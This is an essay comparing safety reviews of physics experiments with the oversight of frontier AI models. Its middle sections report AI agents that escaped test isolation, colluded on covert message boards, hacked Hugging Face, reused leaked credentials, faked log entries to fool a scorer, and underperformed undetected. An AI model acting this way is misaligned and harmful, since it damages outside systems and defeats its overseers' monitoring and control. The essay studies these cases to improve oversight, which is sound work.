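A low error rate can still add up to a large risk if people use a model often enough. The Trinity physicists could treat their question as a single event: either the first bomb would ignite the air or it wouldn't, and everyone would know soon after the explosion. A developer that approves an AI model is approving something that people will copy, connect to other programs, modify and use for months or years. The risk can be low on the day of approval and grow afterwards, in three ways:

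- Repeated exposure: people run the same risk again and again, with a small chance of disaster each time.
- Interaction: many copies of a model influence one another, or society comes to depend on them, and the result is something that no single copy would have caused.
- Added capability: someone gives an approved model new tools, more time to work or further training, and it can then do things the assessors never tested.

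### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

Engels and colleagues, who introduced the Compton constant, point out that it covers only one use of their oversight method. If each use carries the same chance p of losing control, the chance of keeping control through n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for a run of trials without a catastrophe.

They also define a half-life, the point at which the chance of having kept control falls to 50%. Counted in exposures, it is:

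half-life = log(½) / log(1 − p)

At a 10% risk per exposure, the half-life is about 6.6 exposures. At three in a million, Compton's reported limit, it is about 231,000. With one exposure a month, these half-lives are about seven months and 19,000 years.

| Chance of losing control per exposure | Half-life, in exposures | Chance of keeping control through 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 0.003% |
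| 1% | 69 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 90% |
| 3 in a million | 231,000 | 99.97% |

Compton's limit was for a single test. A developer that just met that limit on each of a million exposures would have a 95% chance of losing control at some point.

When the risk p is small, the half-life is roughly 0.69 divided by p, so cutting the risk tenfold makes the half-life ten times as long. Running the risk a tenth as often also makes the half-life, measured in years, ten times as long. Engels and colleagues therefore want to know how often people run the risk as well as how large it is, and they think good policy and design could make people run it much less often.

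They don't say how often an exposure would occur, and a half-life measured in exposures means very little to a developer until it has chosen what to count as one. There are a few a year if an exposure is the launch of a new flagship model, but there may be millions a day if it is each time somebody starts an AI agent.

### What breaks the formula

The formula assumes that every exposure carries the same risk, whatever happened before, and that any one failure is permanent.

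The same flaw may affect every exposure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an oversight method contains a mistake that any superintelligence would exploit at once, and that otherwise the method never fails. The first exposure carries a 10% risk, as in the formula, but a method that survives it will survive the rest. The chance of keeping control through ten exposures is therefore 90%, compared with 35% if each exposure carried an independent 10% risk.

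Risk may also rise from one exposure to the next. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles each time, perhaps because the models keep getting more capable, the chance of having kept control falls below 50% at the tenth exposure. At a constant 0.1%, that would take 693 exposures.

A failure may also leave something behind that makes the next one more likely, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026 during the intrusion into Hugging Face.

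### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

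The main message board began when one agent asked for help with a task that turned out to be impossible. Within a few hours, more than 50 other agents had joined. Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of what followed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

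The agents then organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Others ran experiments because the results would help the group, even though this was likely to make them fail their own tasks. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

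The group also changed what individual agents were willing to do. OpenAI describes one agent that paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated the message as permission and carried on. Of the 533 agents already using the board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. A few refused, and some tried to stop the others from transferring private data.

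Testing agents one at a time would reveal very little of this, and could easily miss the first step. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of setting up a message board. A tester who runs 100 agents has a 1% chance of seeing it happen, but among 20,000 agents the chance that at least one does it is 86%. One is enough, because the rest only have to find the board. A large number of copies can therefore turn a rare behavior into a likely event within days.

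The effects outlasted the agents that caused them. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in a shared system, and used them to regain administrator access. The risk from the later agents therefore depended partly on what the earlier ones had done.

The evidence for this is good but incomplete. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing from the data. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information. The number of messages is therefore more certain than why the agents under investigation sent them. METR thinks those agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's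 scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions.

There is no comparable record of how AI agents interact with society. If hospitals and banks hand more of their work to one company's model, a single flaw can affect all of them, and staff may lose the skills needed to take the work back. Switching the model off would then become more disruptive each year, even if the model never changed. An assessor can't measure that dependence before release, because it doesn't exist yet.

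### An accident during the safety test

The model mainly responsible for the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review at the point of release could not have prevented the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy, played a smaller part, but in the test it ran without the safeguards that customers' versions had.

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to find out the most its models could do. When its researchers later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the tendency to compromise other systems dropped by a factor of more than 100. So a model can be much more dangerous in the laboratory than in the product that a release review examines.

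The physicists reviewed their experiments before running them because the experiment was the dangerous part. AI developers usually treat an evaluation as part of the review. After July 2026, someone also has to judge whether evaluations of the most capable models are safe to run.

Risk can also build up during training. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages during training runs since May. In one run that contributed to the main model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on, and OpenAI says that training reinforced the behaviour. The model that started the July message board had learned in an environment that already had one. A developer that checks for danger only after training ends may find a risk that has been growing for weeks.

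### Capability added after the assessment

A model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. OpenAI gave some of the agents in its tests far more time to reason than its products allow, and the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to join the message board. An approval based on short tasks therefore doesn't cover the same model on long ones.

Customers can make similar changes, such as connecting a model to a company's email or bank account, running a thousand copies where the assessors ran ten, or training it further on their own data. If one of these changes turns out badly, the developer can withdraw a model that it sells access to over the internet, but not weights that people have already downloaded.

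The system around a model changes too. OpenAI warns that establishing a system's security once isn't enough, because people accidentally create gaps when they change other parts of it. An approved model might then be able to reach something it couldn't reach during the assessment, even though nobody has changed the model itself.

The July tests show that extra working time can matter, but they don't show how often approved models become dangerous in ordinary use. A developer can still limit what its approval covers. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched lapses once the model has improved beyond a set margin. A similar condition could cover the model's tools, how long it may work and how many copies run together.

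### The physics cases were not quite one-time either

The LHC has run for years, and its safety reviewers took that into account. Ellis and colleagues compared cosmic-ray collisions with all the collisions planned for the machine, about 10¹⁷ in each of the two main detectors.

Judged only by the number of events, the collider was the harder case. To keep the total risk from both detectors within Compton's limit, the risk per collision would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻²³. The physicists could work with such numbers because one collision doesn't affect the next, and the beam's capabilities don't increase unless engineers rebuild the machine. They also kept checking after approval, reviewing the first data from lead collisions in 2011.

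An AI developer could copy part of this by assessing everything it plans to allow, such as a stated number of agents working for a year with a stated set of tools, instead of a single use. It would then have to decide again before going beyond the plan. But it couldn't go from one use to many the way a collider assessment goes from one collision to 10¹⁷, because its agents, unlike collisions, affect one another.

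Trinity looks like a one-time event only if igniting the atmosphere was the only danger. The physicists were right that the bomb would not ignite the nitrogen in the air, but their calculation did not cover fallout or an arms race. The explosion spread fallout over parts of New Mexico. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, and the arms race that followed put far more people in danger than the test had. The danger from AI might grow in much the same ways as the danger from nuclear weapons did after 1945, when countries carried out many more tests, rival states reacted to each other's arsenals, and the hydrogen bomb made the weapons more powerful.

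Bethe's advice to check every improved bomb before its test addressed the bomb's added power, but not how governments would respond to one another. A developer that proves its model won't escape on the day of release has done something like the ignition calculation, and may have left out how most of the harm will happen.

### Learning from small failures

The half-life formula treats every failure as permanent, but most AI failures aren't. If only one failure in 1,000 is permanent, a 10% chance of failure per exposure means a one in 10,000 chance of permanent loss of control. The half-life then rises from 6.6 exposures to about 6,900.

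Developers can also reduce the risk during use. Suppose the first exposure carries a 10% chance of permanent loss of control, and what a developer learns from each exposure halves the chance for the next. The chance of keeping control throughout then levels off at about 81%, however many exposures follow. The remaining risk of about 19% is still far too high by Compton's standard, but if the risk stayed at 10% per exposure, the chance of keeping control would fall towards zero.

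OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot", paused some of its training and announced many changes. It is isolating its test environments more strictly and training models to stop when a task is impossible. It now requires monitoring the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

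Before July, small failures had not led to much correction. A warning is only useful if it reaches someone who understands it and can stop the work. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The managers who handled a further security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant the board was, and the tests resumed two days later.

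Events after the changes are in dispute. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the complaint California filed on 16 November. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. No court has tested the allegations, and the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. California also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped its test environment during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened.

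If that account is right, OpenAI had become much quicker at noticing. In July, eight days passed between the first commands its agents ran on Hugging Face's servers and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. But two hours is still a long time when agents work this fast. In July, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

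The 80 incidents would also be some evidence that failures are usually recoverable. If they were independent and none was permanent, the chance that the next incident of the same kind would be permanent is below about 4%, with 95% confidence. An upper limit of 4% for each one is a weak guarantee for a developer that expects dozens more, and the next incident may be of a different kind.

### One decisive failure

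People who expect one decisive failure think that learning from mistakes works only while people can still switch a system off and retrain it. Engels and colleagues write that humanity "may only get one chance" to control the first superhuman systems. On this view, the first system that can prevent shutdown and retraining ends that learning, and all the earlier lessons came from systems that couldn't prevent them. The system might also cause no trouble until it has that ability.

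Correcting misbehaviour may give developers a false sense of progress, because the misbehaviour they don't notice remains. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators of the July attack, is similarly pessimistic. Its subtitle calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

The attack offers some evidence for each side. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all small in scale. But where the agents gave a reason, it was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people. They left their reasoning visible, which is largely why investigators could work out what had happened. Investigators would have learned much less from agents that hid their plans from people.

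The incident offers some support for gradual correction. The agents misbehaved on a large scale before they showed any tendency to hide it from humans, so OpenAI had a chance to respond. If later models follow the same pattern, developers will usually see a problem while they can still fix it. That is a reasonable inference from one incident, but a system that waited to misbehave until developers could no longer correct it would give them no such chance.

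Four months after the attack on his company, Hugging Face chief executive Clément Delangue still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Exame notes that this is his personal judgment. It adds that measuring failures like July's helps people build protections but doesn't give a rate for future catastrophes.

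Much of the disagreement is about whether lessons carry over from one model to the next. The 81% in the earlier example depends on every improvement lasting. If each new generation of models brings the risk back up to 10%, the half-life is 6.6 generations again, however well developers corrected the previous ones. Someone can therefore consistently believe both that OpenAI's changes will stop agents like those of July and that they will do little against a much more capable successor.

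Developers can partly test this by correcting a fault in one model, then checking whether the same correction works in a more capable model before that model gets any extra training against the fault. If corrections keep failing at each step up in capability, the case for learning gradually gets much weaker. Repeated success supports gradual correction for the next similar step, though it can't rule out that a model behaves well only because it detects the test.

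## Is a developer certifying its own model like a laboratory reviewing its own experiment?

A developer that checks whether its corrections still work in a stronger model usually decides for itself what counts as passing. Similarly, Brookhaven and CERN each chose the people who judged whether its collider was safe. But both laboratories published their whole safety argument, so outsiders could find mistakes in it without the laboratory's help. Outsiders who want to check an AI developer's conclusion usually need evidence that only the developer holds.

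### Who judged the colliders

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, picked the four reviewers in 1999. None of them worked for the laboratory. Jaffe and colleagues list two at MIT, one at Yale and one at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. One of the four, Frank Wilczek, had already dismissed the strangelet danger in print.

CERN's first panel, which reported in 2003, had six members. *The Black Hole Case*, by the lawyer Eric Johnson, notes that one was a CERN physicist and calls the panel only "ostensibly" independent. The second panel, in 2008, had much closer ties to CERN. Its review, by Ellis and colleagues, lists four of the five members in CERN's theory division and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, at an institute in Moscow. Johnson counts all five as CERN physicists because an earlier version of the review gave Tkachev a CERN affiliation too. The five did not work on the LHC's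 experiments, and CERN never presented them as independent.

One of the five, Michelangelo Mangano, was also judging his own work. The panel's case against stable black holes relied on the paper he had written with Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Giddings was an outsider, and his prediction that the LHC might make black holes had helped start the worry. But in 2006 CERN had accepted his application for a visiting post, which he held in 2009. CERN therefore had ties to both men who made its main argument, though those ties don't show that the calculation was biased.

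Later readers were more independent. Five members of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, including the Dutch physicist Gerard 't Hooft, examined the 2008 review. According to CERN, anonymous referees checked the Giddings and Mangano paper for the journal *Physical Review D*, and the American and German physical societies endorsed the review's conclusions. Those endorsements came from the societies' particle-physics sections, whose members had reason to want the LHC's results. CERN also quotes Wilczek, of the Brookhaven panel, among the physicists who vouched for the LHC's safety.

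### The case against the panels

Adrian Kent objected to how the laboratories chose both their experts and their criteria for going ahead. At Brookhaven, theoretical physicists and administrators developed those criteria without risk professionals or representatives of the public. Kent wanted serious research on the danger well before any such experiment, and he wanted it to include experts with no stake in the experiment.

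What happened after Kent found mistakes in the Brookhaven panel's review supports his argument. The panel withdrew its claim that a bound of about one in 10,000 left a comfortable margin. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought a new authorisation based on the revised version, and in April 2003 its website still sent readers to the original. His account of the authorisation is uncertain, because the Department of Energy had signed its approval before the panel finished. But an approval that didn't depend on the review would hardly be more reassuring.

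Others wanted outsiders to have the power to stop the experiments. The American federal judge Richard Posner argued that they were too risky. Johnson thinks courts should be willing to halt them, and *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) describes how Johnson believes a judge could decide without settling the physics. The judge would ask whether the underlying theory was still in dispute, whether similar experts had made mistakes before, and how much money and work depended on the answer (the LHC had cost €6.3 billion). The judge would also look for conflicts of interest and for groupthink, in which people who want to agree suppress their doubts.

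Critics also point out that the safety argument kept changing while the conclusion stayed the same. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) says that experimenters abandoned old arguments and adopted new ones as theoretical physics undermined them. The argument about black holes went through these stages:

1. In 1999 the Brookhaven panel said that gravity was far too weak for a collider to make one.
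2. Giddings and others then showed that extra dimensions might make gravity strong enough. The 2003 panel accepted that on this theory the LHC would produce black holes, but said they would evaporate at once.
3. In 2004 William Unruh, whose own work had helped to convince physicists that black holes evaporate, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that the matter "remains an open question".
4. In 2008 the second CERN panel argued from the survival of dense stars that even a stable black hole would be harmless.

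This could be ordinary scientific progress. The last argument is much better than the first because people attacked the earlier ones. Unruh himself told the *New York Times* that critics of the LHC had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. But if a conclusion stays the same after each argument for it fails, it is fair to ask what finding would have led the panel to reject it.

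John Ellis, who sat on the 2008 panel, told Cartlidge that there was no scientific motivation for the safety reviews and called them "a foregone conclusion", though he thought people had a right to see CERN demonstrate that its arguments were valid. He meant that cosmic rays had already settled the matter. That attitude is reasonable if he was right about the physics, but it also means that the panel's approval was, by itself, very weak evidence of safety, because the panel was never likely to withhold it. Readers had to judge the argument, which they could do because CERN had published it.

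### NASA and Cassini's plutonium

NASA's Cassini mission is a more concrete example of an agency judging its own risks. In 1997 NASA launched the probe to Saturn with 72.3 pounds (about 33 kilograms) of plutonium-238 to generate electricity. In August 1999 the probe was to pass within 500 miles of the Earth to pick up speed. If it came in too low, it would burn up and spread the plutonium through the atmosphere, where people would breathe it in.

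*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* reports that NASA put the chance of the Cassini probe hitting the Earth during its flyby below one in a million. NASA estimated the chance of a software error sending the probe off course at three in a trillion, and of a navigational design error at seven in ten billion. The flyby went well, but weeks later NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a software error over units. The comparison isn't exact, since most software errors would not have sent Cassini into the Earth. Still, NASA had treated the sort of mistake that destroyed the orbiter as almost impossible.

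Outside experts also disagreed with NASA, and with one another, about the consequences. NASA's figures implied about 5,000 deaths if the probe burned up. The physicist Michio Kaku thought 200,000 was fairer, the biologist John Gofman estimated up to a million, and the radiation physicist Ernest Sternglass suggested 40 million. At a probability of one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 0.005 using NASA's figure and 40 using Sternglass's. Whoever appoints the experts can therefore strongly influence the answer, so the experts' reasons need to be examined even if none of them works for the agency.

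An agency that keeps its own safety record can make a bad accident look like a success, even when it has learned from the accident. In 1964 a satellite launch failed and the plutonium generator on board burned up, scattering its contents around the world. NASA had designed it to do that, on the theory that spreading the material thinly was better than dropping it on one place. After the accident NASA redesigned the generators to stay intact, and two that later fell into the sea did. But a 2012 NASA fact sheet says that in every incident the system "performed as it was designed", and that no launch has ever injured a member of the public. Scaling down NASA's own estimate for Cassini gives a crude figure of about 152 cancer deaths from the 1964 accident, though nobody could trace those cancers to their cause.

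### Can anyone except specialists judge?

People usually defend the collider panels by saying that nobody else was qualified. Don Lincoln, a physicist at Fermilab, told Cartlidge that judges or jurors would have to understand the science fully, and that he would hate to see a project's fate depend on "a silver tongue instead of a scientific fact".

Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, a doctoral thesis in law about the LHC dispute, accepts much of this. If only a small community understands the science, an outside reviewer has to rely on the people under review. A reviewer also cannot easily weigh costs and benefits when nobody can put a probability on the danger. He proposes that reviewers judge the reliability of the assessment rather than the physics. They would look for weak theoretical foundations, faulty scientific work, credulity or neglect among the assessors, and bias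 or outside influence. A bad result would mean that the assessment is not yet as reliable as it should be, but would not automatically lead to a ban.

This is a sensible test, but it can't show whether an experiment is dangerous, because biased people can still be right and several careful people can all make the same mistake. It works best for deciding whether to ask for a better assessment before going ahead.

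The history of the colliders also weakens the claim that only specialists can help. Kent, a quantum physicist who works outside collider physics, found the Brookhaven panel's errors by reading its paper. Johnson, a lawyer, later asked Kent about one of his own figures, and Kent discovered that he had doubled the panel's most pessimistic bound when he copied it. He corrected the mistake in 2015, after it had stood for 12 years. Neither man had an official role or needed permission from a laboratory.

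Kent criticised CERN's theorists even though CERN had helped fund his research. He also held a Royal Society fellowship, so he did not depend on CERN for his living. Outside evaluators of AI could use the same arrangement, since an evaluator with several funders can more easily criticise one of them.

Publication drew poor objections as well as good ones. Otto Rössler, a German scientist best known for his work on chaos theory, calculated that black holes from the LHC might destroy the Earth in little more than five years. CERN didn't answer him formally but arranged for Hermann Nicolai of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics to comment. Nicolai and a colleague found the argument invalid and internally inconsistent. When another critic, Rainer Plaga, proposed a different danger, Giddings and Mangano replied within weeks. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*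 criticizes them for answering only some of his points. Readers can compare Plaga's paper with the reply and judge whether that criticism is fair.

### Who judges a frontier model?

According to Buhl and colleagues, an independent third party typically reviews a developer's safety case before anyone decides whether to release the model. They add that the reviewer can also be someone inside the company, and is sometimes the same body that makes the release decision. By the time of the review, the developer has usually set the capability thresholds and run most of the tests itself.

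There are good reasons to give the developer much of this work. It knows the model best, has the computers to test it, and can adapt its methods as models change. Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, since a safety case starts by assuming the system is unsafe. Safety cases spread through other industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that companies were following design rules without thinking hard enough about whether the result was safe. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that some engineers think safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence about how well they work. They add that developers and regulators still have to build up the staff and procedures to review them properly.

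OpenAI combined several of these roles when it assessed whether it could still monitor GPT-6 Astra. It designed the tests, ran them, published the results in its model card and decided to release the model. Outsiders could read its conclusion that Astra was harder to monitor than an earlier model, but they would have needed both models' full reasoning and OpenAI's internal monitors to repeat the comparison.

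| | RHIC and the LHC | A frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake | Laboratories with large public investments; reviewers who sold nothing | A company that earns money from the model |
| Publication of the argument | In full | Usually test results and risk judgments, without a full safety case |
| Can outsiders reproduce it? | Yes, from published physics and astronomy | Partly, on the version they can use |
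| Standard fixed beforehand | No | Capability thresholds, which the company can change |
| Who can stop the project | The laboratory and the governments behind it | Usually the company |

### Money and access to the evidence

AI developers and collider laboratories have different financial stakes, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. A physicist whose career depends on a collider may want to run it as much as an executive wants to release a product. The pressure recurs more often for an AI developer, which faces it several times a year and can lose customers by reviewing a model carefully. The LHC panel gave its verdict once, and no rival machine was about to start up first.

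Whether others can reproduce the argument matters more. Anyone who knew enough physics could repeat the calculation about dense stars, because the data came from telescopes and the equations were in the paper. CERN's panel also said in advance how experimenters would check its argument about strangelets. The first thousand collisions of heavy nuclei would be enough to begin testing whether the collisions behaved like a hot furnace. The physicists promised to make this one of their first analyses, and a failed prediction would have been public and embarrassing.

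Outsiders can test an AI model too, sometimes very effectively, once they have access to it. But the version customers use has safeguards that the developer may have switched off for its own tests. The model most responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that the public never had. Outsiders can examine a model freely only after the company publishes its weights, and by then the company can't withdraw it.

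AI developers also have a reason for secrecy that the collider physicists lacked. A detailed account of how a model assisted with a biological weapon could help someone make one, so developers should not publish everything about some tests. They could instead give that evidence to outside specialists who keep the dangerous details secret but are free to publish their conclusions. For less sensitive tests, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the safety case include the evaluation script and the names of the experts consulted, which would let others look for errors.

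### Standards and the power to refuse

AI developers do better than the collider laboratories did at setting a standard beforehand. The Brookhaven panel declined to name an acceptable probability. Kent reports that several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven instead discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. He cites a February 2000 Brookhaven memo about the test, written six months after the government approved RHIC.

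If anyone had adopted that standard in advance, the result would have depended on which bound they used. The supernova bound for strangelets, spread over RHIC's ten years, comes to two in a billion per year and narrowly fails. The strongest bound from the Moon passes by a factor of 500, while the weakest usable one fails by a factor of 1,000. Because there was no agreed standard, nobody had to say which bound counted. Kent rejected the standard anyway, because an unavoidable natural risk doesn't entitle people to impose an avoidable one on others.

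A written capability threshold makes it harder to choose the standard after seeing the result, but only if the company keeps to it. Most of the leading developers have moved theirs, according to The Business Times. Buhl and colleagues say a developer must also explain why staying below the threshold makes a model safe enough, and a company that only shows it followed its own rules hasn't done that.

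No outside body has been both willing and able to refuse permission in either case on grounds of catastrophe. Cartlidge reports that opponents of the LHC went to court in Switzerland, Germany and Hawaii and to the European Court of Human Rights, and that no court had ruled on the merits by February 2010. CERN's treaties gave it immunity in Switzerland and France, and the judge in Hawaii held that American funding didn't give the court enough authority over the project. French and Swiss regulators did review an ordinary hazard, the block that absorbs the LHC's beam, but only CERN and the governments that ran it reviewed whether the machine might destroy the planet.

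AI companies have no treaty immunity, so in this respect they are easier to hold to account than CERN was. California, for example, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. But suing after an accident is no use if the accident is extinction or permanent loss of control. For those risks, the only useful power is a regulator's power to withhold approval before anyone uses a model.

### Invited evaluators and binding checks

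After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research. They published unflattering findings, which is good evidence that invited outsiders can be critical, but they worked within limits OpenAI set.

CERN's outside committee also worked by invitation, but it reviewed a document anyone could read, so a sceptic who distrusted the committee could check the physics directly. Someone who distrusts the investigators at OpenAI can't check their work this way without access to the transcripts. When the public can see less, more depends on who the evaluators are and what the company lets them do.

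A company can end a voluntary check whenever it wants. The 16 companies that had promised by 2024 to publish safety frameworks could keep that promise and still write weak ones. A law can require a company to admit evaluators, but how much this helps depends on the law's terms. If a law requires only that a company publish a framework and follow it, the company still sets the standard. If it requires an audit, the auditor may check only whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether the model is dangerous. An outside check comes closest to what the collider critics wanted when the evaluator can demand evidence, publish a disagreement and delay the release without the company replacing them for it.

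Kent would add a second group to attack the safety argument. Arvidsson considers giving outside review to the courts, an existing international organisation or a new international agency. Courts would probably be too slow to examine each AI model, but they could enforce a duty to have someone else examine it.

### Does self-review find what its owners would rather not know?

Insiders sometimes disclose or correct problems in their own work. OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra was harder to monitor and could underperform undetected when told to, and it published both findings when it was about to sell the model. The Brookhaven panel changed its paper when Kent criticised it.

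Such disclosures show that a developer can publish bad news, but not how often it does. Outsiders have no way to count the unwelcome findings that a company doesn't release. If California's untested allegation about OpenAI is right, the public record contained only about a third of the times the company lost control of its agents during testing. A company may have innocent reasons for leaving out minor incidents.

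Finding a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. OpenAI's staff noticed agents using a message board weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but let the evaluation continue. This could happen without anyone hiding anything, because the people who saw the warning didn't grasp its importance and no one outside the company was in a position to insist on action. At Brookhaven too, the decision stood after the error came to light.

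A developer could estimate how much its own review misses by having an outside team test the same model separately and then comparing their lists of problems. Ecologists count fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish from one catch, releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose the developer finds 20 serious problems, the outsiders find ten, and five appear on both lists. The developer found half of the outsiders' ten, which suggests that it found about half of all the problems, so there are about 40 in total. Together the two teams found 25, so about 15 remain.

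The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. But both teams will tend to find the obvious problems, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. A model that hides its abilities from both teams would distort the estimate further. Even a low estimate would give a board or a regulator information that a developer's own list can't. The method would work only if the outsiders started without seeing the developer's list and had the same access to the model as the developer's staff.

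## How did war, its absence and commercial competition affect the decision to go ahead?

Finding a problem before release helps only if the developer is in a position to stop and fix it. How much a project loses by delaying depends largely on who else is doing the same work. The Manhattan Project feared that Germany would build a bomb first, CERN had no competitor for the LHC, and frontier AI developers have competitors a few months behind them.

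### The fear of a German bomb

Nautilus reports that when Oppenheimer took the ignition problem to Compton, they decided they had to continue because German scientists might be building a bomb too, and that they would try to work out the danger to the air and sea in the meantime. This was a reasonable way to save time, because only exploding a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, so the physicists had until the first test to find the answer. AI developers have less room to do this, since a model can cause harm while they are still training or testing it.

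If an American bomb could burn the air, so could a German one, and stopping the American project would have saved the Earth only if the Germans also stopped or failed. Compton oversimplified the choice when he remarked that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind.

But such a danger threatens both sides equally, so both have a reason to avoid it. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in 1970 that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might go on without limit, and got no clear answer. Hitler, he recalled, was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of ruling a planet that had turned into a glowing star. Germany had no bomb because its scientists doubted that they could finish one in time to affect the war, and the money went to the V-2 rocket, not because of Hitler's reaction to this danger.

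The Americans were therefore racing a competitor that had hardly started. Germany surrendered in May 1945, more than two months before the Trinity test, and the project carried on, which shows that a project can continue after the rival that justified it has been defeated. We can't conclude from this that its leaders would have risked destroying the Earth to win the war, because by then the physicists had concluded that the air would not burn, and the United States was still fighting Japan.

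Secrecy also limited who could object. Bethe told Horgan in an interview that even Compton never saw the calculations that settled the question, and that it was still "spooking" Compton when he spoke to Buck in 1959. The 1946 report remained classified until 1973.

Still, careful checking was possible during a race. In 1951, with the United States now racing the Soviet Union, Teller asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the ignition calculation from first principles before the first hydrogen-bomb test. The group found some better methods and reached essentially the same conclusion.

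### A collider without a rival

Nobody else was about to build a machine like the LHC, so a longer safety review would not have let a less careful laboratory run the experiment first. It would have cost CERN money and kept thousands of physicists waiting. CERN still had the only such machine after the magnet fault of 2008 and months of repairs.

Brookhaven was in much the same position with RHIC, but the government approved the collider about six weeks before the safety committee finished its work. Competition can't explain that decision, so a laboratory without rivals may still hurry, perhaps because of its schedule or because its physicists are already sure of the answer.

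### If a careful developer stops

AI developers have a reason for going ahead that CERN lacked. They argue that if a careful company stops, a less careful one will take the lead and everyone will be in more danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a careful company can raise standards elsewhere, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, which usually makes those companies much more interested in the practice.

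The argument has three premises, each of which could be false:

- **Rivals are close.** This would be false if the leader were several years ahead, because it could then stop for a long time without losing its place.
- **Rivals are less careful.** This would be false if they followed the same standards, or if nobody's precautions worked.
- **Leading reduces risk.** This would be false if the careful company's presence made everyone else go faster, and the lost time did more harm than its good example did good.

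In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley uses illustrative numbers to weigh whether to stop alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when you build advanced AI quickly, but only 60% when anyone else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet.

His example leaves out two things, the chance that you won't win anyway and the effect of your taking part on everyone's speed. Let a be the risk of things going badly if the careful company gets there first, and b the risk if another company does. Let p be the chance that the careful company wins if it stays in, and s the extra risk it creates by speeding up the field. Then:

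risk if it stops = b

risk if it stays = pa + (1 − p)b + s

Staying in is safer only if p(b − a) is greater than s. With Dearnaley's figures (a = 20%, b = 40%) and a one in three chance of winning, the company's care lowers the risk by about 6.7 percentage points. If taking part adds more risk than that, the company should stop. If its rivals are only slightly worse, with b at 25%, its care lowers the risk by only about 1.7 points.

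The formula also shows why the argument would have failed for the atmosphere. Nitrogen reacts the same way whoever builds the bomb, so an American bomb was as likely to ignite the atmosphere as a German one, and a and b were equal. Amodei thinks that AI is different, that its chance of disaster isn't fixed, and that careful choices can make the risk "very small". If he is wrong, and nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent AI, then a and b are both high and nearly equal, and a company gains almost nothing by building one first.

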